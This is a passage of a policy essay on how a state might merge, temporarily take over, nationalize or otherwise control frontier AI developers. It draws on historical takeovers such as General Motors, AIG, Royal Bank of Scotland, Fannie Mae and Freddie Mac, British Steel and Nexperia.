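Whoever directs the project would have the country's strongest AI, and nobody outside it would have a comparable system. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the emergencies to plan for. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to refuse new training runs. Such a board would divide power inside the project, but only as long as the president and Congress respected its independence.

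### What a merger could combine

Model weights are the easiest asset to pool, because staff can copy them in hours. Having both developers' weights doesn't give the merged company a single better model, but it could run the two models side by side or train a new one on their outputs.

Contracts for computing capacity are also fairly easy to reassign. But Google trains its models on chips of its own design, while other developers rely heavily on Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt much of their software before a single training run could use all the combined capacity.

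Methods and teams are harder to merge, because researchers may quit and the teams disagree about how to build AI safely. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company, so a merger with OpenAI would put them back with colleagues they chose to leave. RCA is also a warning, because it took over American Marconi's staff almost unchanged, and Howeth blames the former Marconi managers for bringing back the restrictive policies the Navy had hoped to end.

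Research teams can merge successfully. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released its first Gemini model that December. But Google had owned both laboratories for nine years, and no government had ordered either to join a competitor.

### Why one company is easier to direct and harder to replace

A merger can increase state control even if the government buys no shares and gains no new legal powers. An official who wants a policy changed has to persuade one chief executive instead of five. The company also loses less business by obeying. Cedar, the invented developer that refused to drop a restriction on military use, would have lost private customers worth $500 million by agreeing. If Cedar were the only frontier developer, most of those customers would have no competitor to switch to, and it would have much less reason to refuse. The state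 may also be able to set terms while the companies still need its help to merge, as the Navy did when it got its representative into RCA's board meetings.

However, a sole supplier can bargain harder. Suppose a frontier model is worth $10 billion a year to a defence ministry, and a rival charges $2 billion a year for one worth $9 billion. The rival's offer would leave the ministry $7 billion ahead, so it would pay at most $3 billion for the better model. If the two developers merge and withdraw the cheaper offer, the merged company can ask for nearly $10 billion.

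A merger that leaves only one developer also weakens the government's threat to stop a model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. The same order to a sole developer could leave the country, including its armed forces, without a current frontier model, so officials would hesitate to give it.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what officials can do besides taking their business elsewhere. Officials who can make the merged company take their orders, or can replace its managers, lose little when its rivals disappear, but those who rely on contracts and goodwill may end up like Hooper, trying to build up a competitor to the company they helped create.

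## Temporary takeovers and how they end

In a temporary takeover, the state runs a company itself, or decides who runs it, and promises to give up control once a crisis is over. The US Treasury sold its last shares in General Motors within five years of its first loan to the company. The British government took almost seventeen years to do the same with Royal Bank of Scotland, and the American government has controlled the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008.

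### Conservatorship, emergency direction and rescue stakes

In a conservatorship, a public body takes over the powers of a company's directors, managers and shareholders, but the shareholders keep title to their shares. American law provides for this mainly at banks and mortgage companies. A conservatorship starts when a regulator finds a condition listed in statute, such as insolvency or unsafe practices, or when the company's board consents. It is supposed to end when the regulator judges the company sound again or decides to wind it up. A conservator can operate the company in all seven rows of the grid of decisions and rights.

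Emergency laws can also let a state control a company through a trusteeship or a direction. Under a trusteeship, someone the state appoints votes the owner's shares. Under a direction, a minister orders the managers to take particular steps. A state can use either power when there is a threat to something the country needs, such as gas or steel, even if the company is solvent. Either should end when the threat does, or on a date set in the order.

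A government that gives a company directions can quickly end up running it. The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) lets a minister give directions to a steelmaker if its equipment in England is at risk of falling out of use and the minister thinks keeping it in use is in the public interest. A minister who sees a risk that the company will disobey may do anything the company could do to keep the equipment running, including appointing officers and hiring staff, and may enter the site by force. The act has no expiry date.

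A rescue stake is a block of shares that the state buys to stop a company that is short of money from collapsing. It ends when the state sells the shares. Ordinary stakes, like the one in Intel, are usually small, but a rescue stake often gives the state a majority because nobody else will invest. Even then, the state normally leaves the board to run the business.

The sums in this table ignore inflation and the interest on what the governments borrowed.

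| Company | Period of control | Money in | Money back | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrail | 1976 to 1987 | About $7 billion | About $1.9 billion | Profit tests in a 1981 law; a 1986 law ordered a public sale |
| General Motors | 2009 to 2013 | $49.5 billion | $39 billion | A policy of selling as soon as practicable |
| AIG | 2008 to 2012 | Up to $182 billion committed | $205 billion | Repay the loans, then sell the shares |
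| Royal Bank of Scotland | 2008 to 2025 | £45.5 billion | £35 billion | No date for the shares; EU deadlines for selling parts of the bank |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Since September 2008 | $191 billion | $301 billion in dividends | No date; the regulator decides |
| Gazprom Germania | Trusteeship from April 2022; state ownership from November 2022 | About €6.5 billion in capital, plus loans | Depends on a sale | Trusteeship due to expire in September 2022; EU condition to sell most of the shares by the end of 2028 |
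| British Steel | Directions from April 2025; state ownership from July 2026 | £555 million by June 2026 | No repayment schedule | Directions to end "once a solution is found" |
| Nexperia | Government order from September to November 2025; court measures since October 2025 | None | None | The court decides |

### Clean exits

Congress created Conrail from Penn Central and several other bankrupt railways in the American north-east. Conrail began running trains in April 1976 and lost money for years. In 1980 Congress let railways set most of their own prices, and in 1981 it relieved Conrail of its commuter trains and set profitability tests for it. If Conrail failed them, the Transportation Secretary could sell it in pieces.

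Conrail passed, but politicians then argued over who should buy it. In 1985 the Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, chose a rival railway, Norfolk Southern, which offered $1.2 billion. Opponents in Congress feared the sale would reduce competition, and Norfolk Southern withdrew in 1986. Congress ordered a sale to the public instead, and the government sold its entire 85 percent stake in March 1987. Before the sale, Congress also required Conrail to keep spending at least $500 million a year on its track and equipment for some years afterwards.

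The US government left General Motors faster, although no law set a deadline. President George W. Bush made the first loans in December 2008, and the Treasury held about 60 percent of the shares after the company's 2009 bankruptcy. The Obama administration promised to vote those shares only on basic matters such as the choice of directors. It sold almost half its stake in November 2010 and the last shares in December 2013. General Motors' managers also wanted the government to leave, partly because the rescue law limited their pay.

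The Treasury needed to sell its remaining General Motors shares for more than $50 each for taxpayers to break even. It sold them for well below that and lost about $10.5 billion. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* cites the car industry's rescue as an example of investment returns offsetting the cost to taxpayers. That is wrong for General Motors if it counts only the money the Treasury recovered, though the rescue also preserved jobs and tax revenue.

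In September 2008, the Federal Reserve gave an emergency loan of up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt. In return, the government took rights to 79.9 percent of the company. AIG sold large businesses, including its Asian life insurer, to repay what it owed, and the Treasury sold its shares in six offerings between May 2011 and December 2012. In 2015, a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had lacked the power to demand the shares. He awarded the old shareholders no damages because, without the rescue, AIG would have gone bankrupt and left them with nothing. An appeals court later held that the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim.

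### Almost seventeen years at Royal Bank of Scotland

The British government put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and 2009, at an average of about £5 a share, and came to own 84 percent. It sold nothing until August 2015, when it got £3.30 a share. Ministers had hoped for a better price, the bank faced large fines for pre-crisis misconduct, and politicians argued over whether to break it up. The government's stake in the bank, by then called NatWest, fell below half in March 2022, and the government sold its last shares in May 2025.

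Holding the shares for longer does not seem to have reduced the loss. The British government lost about 23 percent of what it put into Royal Bank of Scotland, and the US Treasury lost about 21 percent on General Motors in a much shorter time. The companies were very different, so the comparison is rough, and selling the bank in 2010 might have cost taxpayers even more.

The European Commission, which polices state aid, had required the bank to sell more than 300 branches by the end of 2013. The bank missed that deadline, got an extension to 2017 and spent well over £1 billion trying to separate the branches. The Commission eventually accepted a package of help for smaller banks instead of the sale.

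### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee them for investors. Both were close to insolvency when their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, put them into conservatorship on 6 September 2008, with their boards' consent. The Treasury agreed to cover their losses in return for preferred stock, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders, and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing.

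At first the companies owed the Treasury an annual dividend of 10 percent on its preferred stock, which by August 2012 came to about $19 billion a year. The Treasury and the regulator then replaced the fixed dividend with a "net worth sweep", under which each company paid the Treasury everything it earned beyond a small reserve. The reserve was scheduled to shrink to zero by 2018.

Suppose the two companies together earn $40 billion a year. Under the original terms, the Treasury gets $19 billion and the companies keep $21 billion. After enough years, they have the capital to survive a housing crash on their own, and the regulator can release them. Under the sweep, the Treasury gets all $40 billion, and the companies get no closer to release however much they earn. The Treasury would also give up $40 billion a year by releasing them, rather than $19 billion, before counting what it could earn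 by selling its stake.

In 2013 the companies paid about $130 billion, though much of it came from one-off accounting gains. They eventually paid about $110 billion more than they had received, but under the agreement none of their payments counted as repayment of the Treasury's investment.

The Treasury had a reasonable defence. Before 2012 the companies had sometimes borrowed from the Treasury to pay the dividend they owed it, which used up the support it had promised them. Under the sweep, they owed nothing in a bad year. The Treasury had also announced that it meant to wind the companies down, so the sweep may have followed from a decision not to release them. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the regulator had acted within its powers as conservator, although a jury later awarded shareholders $612 million for breach of an implied promise of fair dealing.

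The conservatorships continued after the sweep ended. Between 2019 and 2021 the Treasury agreed to let the companies keep their earnings again, but each dollar they kept added a dollar to the Treasury's preferred claim. By the end of 2024 that claim was about $340 billion. In June 2026 President Trump valued the two companies at $1 trillion together, while the analyst Bose George's firm valued them at $200 billion to $250 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026). By the firm's estimate, the companies are worth less than the Treasury's claim, so their other shareholders would get something only if the Treasury gave up part of it.

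Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that he imagined tackling the question of who should own Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November the push to privatize them had fallen apart, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026).

### When control turned into ownership

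At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom tried to transfer its German subsidiary, Gazprom Germania, to an obscure Russian company that ordered its liquidation. The subsidiary supplied gas to German utilities and owned the country's largest gas storage facility. On 4 April the German economy minister made the federal energy regulator trustee of the subsidiary's shares until 30 September. The regulator could vote the shares and replace the managers.

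In May Russia put sanctions on the company and cut off its gas, so it had to buy replacements at crisis prices. The German state bank lent it billions, and the government extended the trusteeship under a different law. By November the company needed new capital, and returning the company to Gazprom was unthinkable. The government wrote the old shares down to zero and issued new ones to itself, ending a trusteeship that had lasted a little over seven months. The European Commission approved the new capital on condition that Germany cut its holding to no more than a quarter plus one share by the end of 2028.

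British Steel followed the same course over fifteen months. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said in March 2025 that it was losing £700,000 a day and planned to close the country's last two working blast furnaces, in Scunthorpe. Officials advised ministers on 28 March that there was "no affordable solution" to keep making steel there, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). Three days later they learned that the company's orders for raw materials were being cancelled or diverted. A furnace that cools is very expensive to restart, so Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the emergency act that day.

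Officials arrived on site that day, and Jingye's representatives lost access to the premises and the accounts. Although Jingye kept all the shares, government statisticians found that the rescue would add £900 million to one measure of public liabilities, according to City AM's *Saving British Steel leaves taxpayers with £900m bill*.

In November 2025 the government said that it would end its directions "once a solution is found" and that it wanted private investors to share the cost of modernizing the plant (UK Parliament, *British Steel*, 2025). It set no deadline or test for ending the directions. The National Audit Office concluded in March 2026 that the department had intervened "without a clear exit strategy".

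The UK government failed to find a buyer for British Steel (AAP, *UK nationalises British Steel in 'public interest'*), and on 14 May it introduced a bill to let it take steel companies into public ownership. By then it had provided £484 million (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June, MPs considered requiring the government to look for a private buyer for any steelmaker it nationalized (Vaz, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*).

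The UK government nationalized British Steel in July 2026. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), a minister told the Commons on 16 July that an independent valuer would decide the compensation due to the former owner, Jingye, which "could be nil". One MP complained that the House had "still not been told how any of this is going to end". Jingye Steel (2026) promised legal action against officials and managers over what it called a hasty takeover without any operating plan.

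The Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) reported that the state was still spending £1.3 million a day in September and found no credible plan for making the company cover its costs. An official estimate had put the local economic cost of closure at up to £802 million over five years. At £1.3 million a day, public spending would exceed that figure around the end of 2026. This comparison excludes the value of being able to make steel in wartime, a large part of the government's case.

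### A Dutch order and a court that stayed

In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law, that let a minister block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company, had bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. The government acted because it was worried about Nexperia's governance and Europe's supply of chips, not because the company needed rescue money. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which threatened car production in Europe, and the minister suspended the order in November.

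Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia when the minister ended the government's intervention, because a court's measures remained in place. In October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, had suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia and put almost all of Wingtech's votes under independent administration, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia's European managers had asked the court to act.

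Nexperia has since split in practice. Its court-appointed officials say that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries and has cut them off from the rest of the company. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. Wingtech has sued in China for 8 billion yuan and to regain control of Nexperia. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a rival supply chain, according to Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

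On 11 November 2026 the court confirmed that the officials may look for long-term solutions, and ordered Wingtech not to interfere, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials will ask investors about buying a minority or majority stake. Wingtech says the officials have already proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and a minority stake in everything else, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its stake. They also argue that returning control to Wingtech would expose Nexperia to export controls in several countries. A Dutch court can't remove those controls, so how the takeover ends now depends partly on other governments.

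### What makes an exit quick

A sale date set by law or by a competition authority helps most when officials would rather keep control of the company. No such date was necessary for General Motors and AIG because the government, the managers and private investors all wanted state ownership to end. A company can also miss its deadline and get another, as Royal Bank of Scotland did when it had to sell branches.

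A ready market for the shares matters more. The US Treasury could sell its shares in General Motors and AIG in stages on the New York Stock Exchange as their prices recovered. British Steel had no such market, and the British government couldn't find an acceptable buyer. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have many potential investors, but they would first have to raise or retain huge amounts of capital.

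The state has good reason to give up a company that loses money, but few buyers will want it, as British Steel shows. A profitable company is easy to sell, but the state may prefer to keep the profits. General Motors and AIG recovered enough to attract investors, and the Treasury had no arrangement for taking all their earnings before it sold its stakes.

Agreement about what the company should become probably matters most. Almost everyone in Washington wanted General Motors to be an ordinary car company again. Nobody has settled whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac should be private companies with a government guarantee, private companies without one, or public utilities, and they remained in conservatorship for years after the sweep ended. Eight well-known cases can't prove that this factor outweighs the others, especially since the healthier companies' futures were also easier to agree on.

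### A conservator at an AI developer

Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer at Elm, a fictional frontier developer, and copies the weights of its newest model. Elm earns $8 billion a year before tax and has plenty of cash. Congress has passed a law (none exists today) that lets the Commerce Secretary appoint a conservator after a serious theft. The conservator dismisses the head of security, cuts the number of employees with access to the weights from 400 to 30, and postpones the next release. Elm's shareholders still own the company but can't vote the conservator out.

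The law could fix much of the exit in advance:

- The conservatorship ends after 180 days unless Congress votes to extend it.
- It ends sooner if Elm passes a set test. For example, professional attackers with an ordinary employee's access must fail to copy the weights in 60 days of trying.
- An outside body that doesn't answer to the conservator runs the test, and a court can enforce the result.
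- Elm's profits stay in Elm, and the state pays the conservator.
- The conservator may not sell the weights, issue new shares or sign contracts that outlast the conservatorship.
- A new worry about Elm requires a new order, with its own evidence.

Extending Elm's conservatorship requires a vote in Congress because officials find it easy to renew their own powers. In September 2022, Germany put the German business of Rosneft, a Russian oil company, under a six-month trusteeship, which it had renewed six times by September 2025. Congress might also extend Elm's conservatorship, but its members would have to do so publicly.

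The rule on profits is meant to avoid the incentive to prolong government control that the sweep created. At the 21 percent federal tax rate, the Treasury collects about $1.7 billion a year from Elm whoever runs it. If the Treasury also took the remaining $6.3 billion in profit, it would lose that amount each year by giving Elm back.

Some conditions are much harder to write. While improving Elm's security, the conservator might discover that the company's next model can design a dangerous virus. Under the last rule in the list, the Secretary would need a new order, but few officials would risk handing back the company on day 180 while that order was still in dispute. Elm also cannot undo the first theft by passing a test, so the conservator can only make another theft less likely.

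The older cases are also a poor guide because most of those companies were failing. Their owners had little left to lose, and the state could claim control because it had put in money. It also had a fairly clear measure of success, since the General Motors rescue had plainly worked once investors would buy the company's shares. A share price can't show whether Elm's weights are safe. Compensation would differ too. The judge in the AIG case refused it to shareholders because their shares would otherwise have been worthless, but a judge could not refuse Elm's shareholders for that reason, because they could point to what their company was worth the day before the takeover.

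Nexperia is the closest precedent, because the state intervened in a working business for reasons of security and governance. It suggests that the parts of Elm beyond the conservator's reach, such as foreign offices and rented data centres abroad, could break away or stop cooperating. Elm's staff could do the same. If 3 percent of its researchers resigned each month, about 17 percent would be gone after six months and 31 percent after a year. A railway can wait several years for a new owner, but a free model might match Elm's best within months.

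Besides money, the state might come to depend on Elm's models. A conservator could give intelligence agencies early access to them, and after a year those agencies would have their own reasons to oppose the conservator's exit. The law could reduce that temptation by making the government pay the same price as other customers and ending any special access on the day the conservator leaves.

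## Permanent takeover

In a permanent takeover, the state acquires a company, or reserves the company's line of work for itself, without promising to give it back. On the grid of decisions and rights, a complete takeover puts the company under "operate" in all seven rows, at least on paper. The Cairo Review warns that "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. People use the word for at least five different acts, each of which gives a government something different.

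### Five things called nationalization

| Act | What the state has on the first day | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying all the shares by agreement | The whole company, including its weights, contracts and debts, and the right to choose its managers | Any hold on staff who want to leave |
| Compulsory purchase by statute | The same, without the owners' consent | A settled price, and probably the founders' cooperation |
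| Seizing particular assets | Data centres, or a copy of the weights and code | The team that would make the next model |
| Banning private work | A country with no private frontier developer | A developer of its own |
| Putting the staff under state employment | The right to direct their work | Weights and computers, unless it takes those too |

A government can buy a whole company only if the shareholders who control the votes agree to sell. At Anthropic, a government that bought every publicly traded share would still need the consent of the founders, who hold a narrow majority of the votes on almost everything. To get Google's AI work, a government would have to buy the search and advertising business too, or persuade Google's parent company to separate the two first.

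A statute allows the state to take over a company without its owners' consent. The legislature provides for the transfer of the shares and leaves a valuer or a court to set the price afterwards, as with British Steel in July. The former owners may dispute the price for years, but the state runs the company in the meantime.

Officials can also take a data centre without taking over the company. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that another developer could put existing computing capacity to use within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. Model weights are even easier to take. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) describes them as billions of dollars of research in a file that fits on a thumb drive. But if the state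 takes only a copy, the company can keep selling its model and train a better one.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the clearest American example of a ban on private work, reserved the production of bomb material to a federal commission. Congress began letting private companies own reactors in 1954. A similar act for AI could allow only the state to train models above some level of capability. Anthropic would keep its offices and shareholders but couldn't make a successor to its current models. The ban would not apply to Moonshot in China or remove open weights that people have already downloaded.

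The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose state employment in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They would run the companies' research like national laboratories and their data centres like water or power utilities. They would pay researchers on civil service terms and let the dissatisfied go elsewhere. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, a small fraction of what a leading AI researcher earns. Most existing national laboratories avoid that limit, because contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's seventeen and their scientists are not federal employees.

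### The argument that a seizure would fail

The case that a government could take over a frontier developer and end up with very little goes like this:

1. Much of the developer's value is in its staff and in knowledge that nobody has written down.
2. The staff can leave, or stay and work less hard.
3. When they do, rivals pull ahead within months.
4. The state therefore owns something that is rapidly losing its value.

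jhallard illustrates the argument with an invented sequel to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government compels the company to retrain Claude without certain refusals. There is no mass walkout, but three or four important researchers resign within a month and the rest stop working late, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Investors take fright, the government rescues the company in exchange for board seats, and Claude's development ends up moving "at the speed of Lockheed Martin".

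The financial part of this story is outdated. It depends on the company being far from profitable and having to keep raising money, but Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The part about staff is harder to dismiss.

#### Is the value in the staff?

According to jhallard, there is no formula for making a frontier model. Researchers get good results that they can't explain, and a handful of people can make the difference between a leading developer and an average one. Pay differences support this, since an AI researcher at the 99th percentile may earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th. Meta hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still hadn't rejoined the leaders.

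If a company can hire the stars and still fail, as the Meta case suggests, I think much of the knowledge is held by teams rather than individuals. A government that drove away a few stars might do serious damage, but the rival that hired them wouldn't necessarily gain what the government had lost.

The models a developer has already trained are also worth more than the argument implies. Anthropic earns most of its money by selling access to finished models. Running those models takes engineers and computers, but not the researchers who would probably resign first.

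The premise about staff is also getting weaker, as jhallard concedes. Every frontier developer is trying to automate its research. By December 2026 AI models wrote most of the code at the leading developers and did a growing share of the research, and Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic had warned in June about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, on jhallard's account, but one that depends on 15 executives overseeing automated research is more like a defence contractor, which officials have decades of experience dealing with. As models take over the research, a developer's value shifts from its staff's knowledge to its weights and computers, which a state can seize.

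Nobody knows how many of a developer's employees AI models will replace. Models may be unable to replace the last fifty, who would then have more bargaining power than ever.

#### Would they leave?

The best evidence that employees would quit comes from OpenAI. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

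But the signatories only threatened to leave, and InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them as saying that they "may choose to resign". Altman was back within days and the mass resignation never happened, so we can't tell how many would have left. The signatories also wanted their old company back under Altman, and many stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares. A government that kept the managers and honoured the shares might face much less resistance from staff.

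They could also leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. If the state took over OpenAI alone, Anthropic and Google could make the same offer. If it took over all three companies, or banned private frontier work, researchers who wanted to stay in the field would have to work for the state or move abroad. Officials could put particular pressure on the many researchers who hold work visas, but they could not force anyone to have good ideas. Other researchers could retire, since a surprising share of the core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to jhallard.

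The premise is therefore a strong argument against seizing a single developer, but a much weaker one against taking over the whole field. Schneier and Sanders similarly assume that the government could offer civil service pay because it would act after a crash, when few private employers could pay more.

#### Would rivals pull ahead?

If a takeover halved a developer's pace of research for a year, the developer would lose about six months of progress. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model in December was 93 days behind the closed ones, so after a year of slower research the state's model could be about three months behind an open-weight Chinese model. This assumes that Moonshot keeps up its pace without a leader to learn from, which is doubtful if part of its progress comes from studying American models.

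Automation makes such delays more harmful. If AI models doubled the speed of research everywhere else, a three-month reorganization would put the state's developer as far behind as a six-month one would today.

A government can hold back domestic rivals because they need computers, electricity and permits. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended using the Defense Production Act to move AI data centres up the queue for gas turbines and transformers. Officials could use the same power to move a competitor down the queue. They have less influence over foreign developers, and it comes mainly from controls on chip exports. According to jhallard, the irony of a takeover is that the United States spends heavily on chip controls to protect a lead of a few months, and a badly handled takeover could lose it.

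#### What a wasting asset is good for

jhallard estimates that a model the government obtained and never updated would fall behind the best closed models within a quarter, and perhaps behind what hobbyists can run at home within a year. A takeover meant to keep the country ahead would therefore fail if the government didn't keep updating the model.

A takeover that slows a developer's research can still serve other aims. A government that wanted to find and fix flaws in its own power grid before an enemy found them might need the best model for only a few months. One that thought frontier research too dangerous to continue would take over the developer in order to slow it down. A government that wanted the developer's profits would do worst, because it would pay the current price for a company whose earnings depend on its future models.

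### What it would cost

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. The government also generally needs a statute authorizing the taking. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts how President Truman seized the steel mills by executive order in 1952, the steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

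Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. The November share offer valued it at $1.5 trillion, almost four times as much, and Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price. Buying the whole company at that price would cost about $2.2 trillion, roughly two fifths of the federal government's annual revenue, and buying OpenAI and Google too would cost more. Borrowing the $2.2 trillion at 4 percent would cost nearly $90 billion a year in interest, compared with Anthropic's cash surplus of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

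A ban on private frontier work might be far cheaper, because American courts don't usually treat a ban on a line of business as a taking of property. Waiting for a crash would also lower the price. Refusing to pay rarely works where courts can review the terms. France's Constitutional Council struck down the first version of the 1982 nationalization act partly because it compensated shareholders inadequately, and the government had to offer more.

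### Who wants a full takeover

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, made the bluntest call for nationalization in 2026. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and admitted that he hadn't known how much France paid to nationalize companies in the 1980s.

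Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, which is a poor fit. The act lets the government put its orders first, but Lawfare notes that it doesn't mention acquiring equity. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier piece in Ackerman's newsletter, accepts that the act doesn't grant absolute authority and cites the steel case. His proposal would require Congress to pass a new law and the courts to accept a price of zero.

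Schneier and Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. Investors giving up looked more plausible in August, when they wrote, than after Anthropic's share sale in November. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than the 50 percent stake Senator Bernie Sanders asked for. It argues partly from fairness that executives who predict their products will destroy livelihoods on a massive scale have little reason to complain when the public takes a share. The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026) reports that Alex Karp of Palantir predicted full nationalization within two years, which he meant as a warning to other executives.

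#### The clause in Senator Blackburn's bill

The word "nationalization" also appears in draft legislation. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worked with the White House on the draft she released on 18 March. Her office's text would have the Energy Department test advanced models and develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, omits that clause.

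Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had used the same clause six months before Blackburn, in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill defines superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a congressional resolution approving it became law. The department might therefore be monitoring the wrong models when superintelligence emerged.

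Both texts only ask officials to prepare options, and neither would nationalize anything. More immediately, they would require developers to hand over weights, code and training data on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects to both parts. Government copies of the weights would give spies another target, it argues, and the Energy Department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014. The same worry applies to any takeover, since the government would have to protect the weights it acquired. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study finding that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. That finding supports helping the companies with security, which doesn't require owning them.

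### Who rejects it

According to Futurism, Altman thinks a takeover is possible but said it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". David Sacks, the former White House adviser, opposes nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He has also told conservatives that the next Democratic administration will use the AI regulations they now favour against them.

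Adam Thierer makes the fullest case against permanent takeover for the R Street Institute. He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials who own AI companies would pick winners and then protect them. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help fix the board, but Kahn decided it was so close to the airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it. However, the board regulated private airlines and owned none of them, so the example counts at least as much against close regulation as against ownership.

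Thierer's other objection is about speech. A government that owned a chatbot could control what the chatbot told people about the government, a power it would not gain by owning a steelworks. How serious this is depends on which of the five acts the state chooses. If it owned one developer, dissatisfied users could switch to another, but a ban on private work would leave Americans with the state's model, foreign models and whatever open weights were still in circulation.

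## Where soft nationalization begins

A state that buys all of a company's shares and chooses its managers has clearly nationalized it. There is much less agreement about lesser forms of control, which many writers on AI call "soft nationalization". Some use the term for government ownership of non-voting shares, and others for an order that restricts a model. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, has applied it to almost anything a government might do to an AI company.

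### Thirteen groups of levers

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis published the fullest account of the term in August 2024. They were partly answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who had predicted that the US government would bring frontier research into a single state-run project. Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely because policymakers would fear losing the country's technical lead, a takeover would face huge legal and practical obstacles, and the government could probably protect national security by other means.

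One paper defines total nationalization as a state taking full ownership and control. It defines soft nationalization as a wide range of "policy levers" that increase state control and may let a government reach its goals without full ownership. It sorts these levers into thirteen groups, most of which include options ranging from mild to severe.

| Group | A mild lever | A severe lever |
|---|---|---|
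| Oversight | Access to data on usage and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | State approval or appointment of executives |
| Joint projects | A one-off contract | Merging the company's teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above some threshold |
| Customers | A list of major customers | A state agency as the only distributor |
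| Uses | Reports of misuse | A state agency that decides every use |
| Computing | Reports of computing capacity | State ownership of the main data centres |
| Personnel | Security clearances | State employment, in the extreme case by conscription |
| Research | Classifying some findings | State ownership of the company's intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of break-ins | Compulsory security practices and government audits |
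| Containment | Testing models in isolation | A federal off switch |
| Shares | A minority stake | Buying the whole company |
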